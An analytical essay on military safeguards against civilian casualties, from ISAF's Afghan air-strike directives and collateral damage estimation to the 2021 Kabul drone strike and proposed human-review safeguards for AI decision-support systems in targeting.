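### The Afghan directives on air strikes

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, had restricted air strikes before. In January 2009, NATO (2009) presented a directive from ISAF's commander, General David McKiernan, as a key step towards avoiding civilian casualties. On 4 May, an air strike in Bala Baluk district killed 64 civilians, according to the United Nations mission's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (UNAMA, 2010). That month, the defence secretary called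 for McKiernan's resignation, citing a need for fresh thinking, and General Stanley McChrystal took over in June.

McChrystal issued his own directive on 2 July, telling commanders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against residential compounds and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the goal was to restrict such support to forces in imminent danger of being overrun. Garamone (2009) explained in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* that troops could break contact and wait if their enemy took cover in a compound. They kept the right to defend themselves. McChrystal also revised the SOP on escalation of force, which governs warnings and shots at, for example, an approaching car.

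The figures below come from UNAMA. Its 2010 results appear in *Parties to Afghan conflict should escalate protection of civilians in 2011*. The 2008 figure in the second row is calculated from the reported 28 per cent fall.

| Civilians killed | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| By Afghan government and international forces, including air strikes | About 828 | 596 | 440 |
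| By all sides | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |

The 2010 fall came even though these forces used aircraft much more than in 2009. UNAMA wrote that the 2009 fall "appears to be a result" of the directive.

Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, went further by adjusting for the amount of fighting. They found that ISAF killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the directive and 0.02 after it. The insurgents' figure stayed near 0.15, so the fighting had not simply become safer for civilians.

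However, the ISAF figure started to fall in late May, before McChrystal took command or signed the directive. Felter and Shapiro attribute this to the command's new emphasis on civilian casualties. Part of the fall could also be statistical, because they plot four-week averages and the Bala Baluk strike would have dropped out of the average at about that time. The directive applied to every unit, so there was no comparison group. ISAF also got a new command structure in 2009, and more than 30,000 extra troops were due by mid-2010. Felter also had an interest in the result, because he had led the ISAF team that explained the policy to the troops.

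It is therefore uncertain how much of the fall was due to the written directive. But pressure from the top, including the directive, very probably changed what troops did. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of ISAF-caused casualties, provides separate support for this, citing a 50 per cent drop in civilian casualties from escalation of force after new directives on that subject.

#### Why troops complied

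Many soldiers resented the restrictions. A Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled compound and had one man seriously wounded. The platoon requested a missile strike from a helicopter, was refused, and had to withdraw. Another Ranger commander said that his men complied largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble with ISAF's leaders.

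His explanation fits Feaver's account of detection and penalty. A bombed house was hard to hide, and the Afghan president sent his own investigators. An analyst in a headquarters who skips an imagery check leaves much less evidence, so a similar order might work less well there. Allison's theory also fits, because soldiers already knew how to break contact and wait.

Some commanders seem to have imposed stricter rules than the order required. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he barred subordinates from tightening the rules further without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*. He kept most of the order's substance. Stars and Stripes' *New clarified rules issued for Afghan fight* quotes his rule for missing information: "If unable to assess the risk of civilian presence, fires are prohibited". Officials kept the rule's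 two exceptions secret. The rule normally stopped a strike when the risk to civilians was unknown, whereas the strike at Minab went ahead with an outdated record.

The directive also failed at least once. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz while villagers were collecting the fuel. UNAMA counted 74 civilians killed. Klein had obtained the aircraft by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were. This is a case of nominal compliance, because he used the wording the procedure required but defeated its purpose. It does not count as an override because it was a single decision.

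#### What the restraint cost

The number of civilians killed by all sides kept rising. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower protected the Taliban too, which probably contributed to the rise. The effect on ISAF's own losses is disputed. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006. Comparing those two years cannot rule out extra deaths in 2009 and 2010. Critics described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argue that the same restraint in a large war would make troops hesitate and lead to more deaths.

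Later leaders moved in the opposite direction. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) reports that commanders in the campaign against Islamic State argued that winning fast would save more civilians than caution. Clark's *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes* reports that the defence secretary loosened the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017, and that civilian casualties from them reached a record the next year. These changes were authorised, and troops adapted to them as they had to McChrystal's.

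### The no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate

McChrystal's directive relied on commanders to remember his intent in each fight. For planned strikes, the paperwork itself includes two safeguards for civilians, the no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described both in a 2009 instruction that later became public, though newer editions may differ.

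The no-strike list records the location of each protected place. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but staff need evidence of that use before they remove the place from the list.

The estimate has five levels:

1. Staff confirm the identity of the target and look for civilians or protected objects nearby.
2. They check whether a broad class of weapon, such as guided bombs, would endanger those people or objects.
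3. They repeat the check for a specific weapon.
4. They see whether a different fuse, aim point or direction of attack would remove the danger.
5. They estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

Staff stop at the first level where they assess the risk as low. A warehouse alone in a field might need only level 1, while one beside a block of flats could reach level 5. At level 5, the main inputs are the size and use of each building within the weapon's reach, the time of day, and a table of typical population densities. In an invented example, 1,000 square metres of flats lie within reach and the table gives three people per 100 square metres at night, so staff assume that 30 people are there. If they expect the blast to hurt half of them, they estimate 15 casualties.

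The level also affects who may approve the strike. A low level usually leaves the decision with a commander in the theatre, though the orders that name the commander for each level are mostly secret. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike needed approval from Washington if the estimate exceeded 30 civilian deaths, according to Marc Garlasco, who then worked on high-value targeting at the Pentagon.

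The procedure is hard to skip because the approving officer expects a result. But the result can be badly wrong, most seriously when staff have misidentified the target. The estimate covers civilians around a military target, so if staff have recorded a school as a barracks, they may not count the people inside. Misidentification is common. *Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, draws on CNA's analysis of thousands of incidents and reports that in many of them forces had mistaken civilians for military targets.

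The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence staff cannot predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target.

The no-strike list has a different weakness because it works only if it reaches the people who fire. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz that was on the list, killing 42 people. Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off early without loading the list, and that headquarters received the coordinates about a minute before the attack but did not recognise them as the hospital's. Software that compared every set of coordinates with the list could have caught this error.

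### From the Kabul strike to the 2022 action plan

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and intelligence had warned that the next attack might involve a white Toyota. The strike team had watched the car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers he loaded probably held water.

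The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September after The New York Times questioned its account. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought only a viewer looking for a child would notice. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions.

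By the four-part test, the misidentification was a single mistake, and the absence of a challenger was a gap in procedure.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan on civilian harm in January 2022 and approved it that August. The Kabul strike was one reason, and another was that The New York Times had published hundreds of the Pentagon's own assessments of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) divides the work that followed into four functions: building a picture of the civilian environment, mitigating harm, assessing it and responding to it. The plan covered all four. It also included Said's idea of a designated challenger, as part of a wider effort to prevent misidentification.

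Some of this became binding. Congress wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022. A departmental instruction of December 2023 required commands to integrate civilian harm mitigation into their planning and to assess reports of harm. But neither step required a civilian-harm specialist to sign off on each strike. The practice of reviewing individual targets spread only by custom, and leaders later cut most of the reviewers.

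### Safeguards proposed for AI-DSS

The fullest set of proposals is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 experts from military, legal, technical and other fields. Its recommendations include limits on the speed of decisions, review by several operators, logs of the targeting process, and ways to slow or switch off a system. The researchers gathered these practices through surveys, interviews and workshops, so the toolkit shows what experienced people advise but not whether the advice reduces errors. In an earlier report from the project, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), Nadibaidze warns against reducing human decisions to a veto or "nominal approval".

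An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, comes closer to a unit's SOP. It proposes five draft procedures for units to try, including a second authority for high-risk strikes, a flag for doubtful training data and a script of five questions for the legal officer. In the article's opening scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to decide and the lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The questions are good, but with six seconds for each question and its answer, people would probably recite the script without thinking it through.

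The table sets out seven mechanisms, some from these two sources and some from the problems in earlier cases.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | How staff could defeat it | Closest test or experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Approvals in seconds | Leave the file open and do something else | Laboratory experiment on food choices |
| Limit on approvals per person | Fatigue and long queues | Approve files under a colleague's name | American limits on cancer-screening slides |
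| Forced independent check | Reviewers who repeat the software's label | Ask a colleague for the answer first | Same food experiment, and flight simulations |
| Seeded errors | Falling vigilance as software improves | Learn to recognise planted files | Airport baggage screening |
| Log of refusals | Rejected targets that return to the queue | Paste in a stock reason | Mainly useful to investigators |
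| Data expiry date | Outdated records | Renew hundreds of records at once | Warnings on Iranian targets in 2026 |
| Authority to slow the tempo | Quotas and rushed preparation | Appoint someone too junior to use it | Afghan directives |

**Waiting and answering first.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants also liked these designs less, so headquarters staff who could design their own workflows might soon drop them.

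A second reviewer may add very little without separate evidence. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews who saw the same faulty automation in a flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

**Limits per person** already exist in American medical laboratories. Federal rules let one technician examine at most 100 cervical-smear slides a day, over no less than eight hours, an average of almost five minutes per slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10 per cent of the slides judged normal. The evidence comes from long practice rather than a controlled trial, but it shows that an institution can cap careful visual work and sample the results. A targeting cell with such a cap would need more reviewers or fewer targets, and staff would have a strong reason to cheat if the commander changed neither.

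There is better evidence for **seeded errors**, which are inserted deliberately to test reviewers. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers who searched images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. As software improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers come closer to the second condition. Airport scanners address the same problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons and notifying the screener afterwards that the picture was a test.

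If 10 of 1,000 target files contained real errors, adding 100 files with planted errors would raise the share of faulty files from 1 per cent to 10 per cent and increase the reviewers' work by a tenth. The software would have to remove every planted file before any could reach a weapon, and supervisors would have to give frequent feedback. If the planted errors were all of one familiar type, reviewers would learn to look only for that type.

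An expiry date on a target record can trigger a warning, as it did in the databases before the Minab strike, or a block. A block would force someone to update the record or sign a waiver for that one target. The AutoPractices experts similarly propose criteria for how long the software itself can run before staff review or retest it.

**Authority to slow the tempo** differs from the other six measures because it can create the time they need. The toolkit calls one version "tactical patience", the same term ISAF's leaders used. McChrystal's order worked with a theatre commander's authority behind it. A captain who is formally allowed to pause the queue is in a much weaker position if the colonel wants sixty targets by evening.

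Before relying on the tests from civilian life, an armed force would have to repeat them in its own targeting exercises.

### Control at approval or in design

Most of these safeguards try to improve the human decision late in the process. Michael Santoro, a management professor, thinks the main safeguard should come earlier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Any rule for reacting to white vans will miss some attackers or kill some innocent drivers. He argues that leaders should decide how to balance these errors in advance and build that decision into the system, because an operator under stress will balance them inconsistently. People would still monitor the system for general failure, but they would not be the main check on each target.

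An invented example, in which 100 of 1,000 buildings are military, supports part of his case. At a loose setting, the software flags 90 military buildings and 90 civilian ones. At a strict setting, it flags 70 military buildings and 9 civilian ones. If reviewers caught half of the civilian buildings flagged at the loose setting, 45 would still get through. The strict setting would let through only 9 without any review, though it would miss 20 more military buildings. In this example, the threshold matters more than the reviewers' care.

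Santoro also responds to the objection that combat is too novel for a model, arguing that a hurried operator would cope no better. He disputes the complaint that nobody would be accountable, saying that designers, buyers and commanders can each answer for their own negligence, as soldiers already do.

The best objection is that a carefully set threshold cannot correct an error in the data. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the software will probably flag it at either setting. Monitoring for general failures would also miss the error, since one wrong building in a thousand looks like normal performance. Santoro's case against late review assumes that the operator is short of time and knows no more than the system does. That is often true of an incoming missile, but not of a building that has stood in the same place for years, because an analyst can order a new image or look up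 the local schools.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also doubts that a person in front of a screen provides much safety. She puts more weight on testing, doctrine and training. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch better. But targeting systems are harder to test. Engineers know what a good launch looks like and can test it thousands of times, whereas nobody can test a targeting system against every building in a country, and often nobody learns afterwards whether the target was valid.

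The case for control at approval is that the approving officer can act on current facts and can refuse. The Cove article makes this case in legal terms, arguing that an Australian commander answers to Australian law, whoever built the recommendation. The strongest objection is that this officer may bear the responsibility without the means to exercise it. In the article's scenario, the commander did not build or review the model, has never met the partner analysts who studied the target, and has a minute and a half to decide, so even a fully attentive commander could still approve a wrong target.

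The two positions conflict more over planned targets than over fast defensive fire, where few people expect careful individual review. For planned targets, the threshold and the file need separate checks, because either can fail while the other works. The AutoPractices experts add that senior leaders may believe they have more control than earlier design decisions have left them. An SOP could reduce that risk by requiring the commander to approve the threshold by name, with its expected error rate, and to approve any later change before staff use it.
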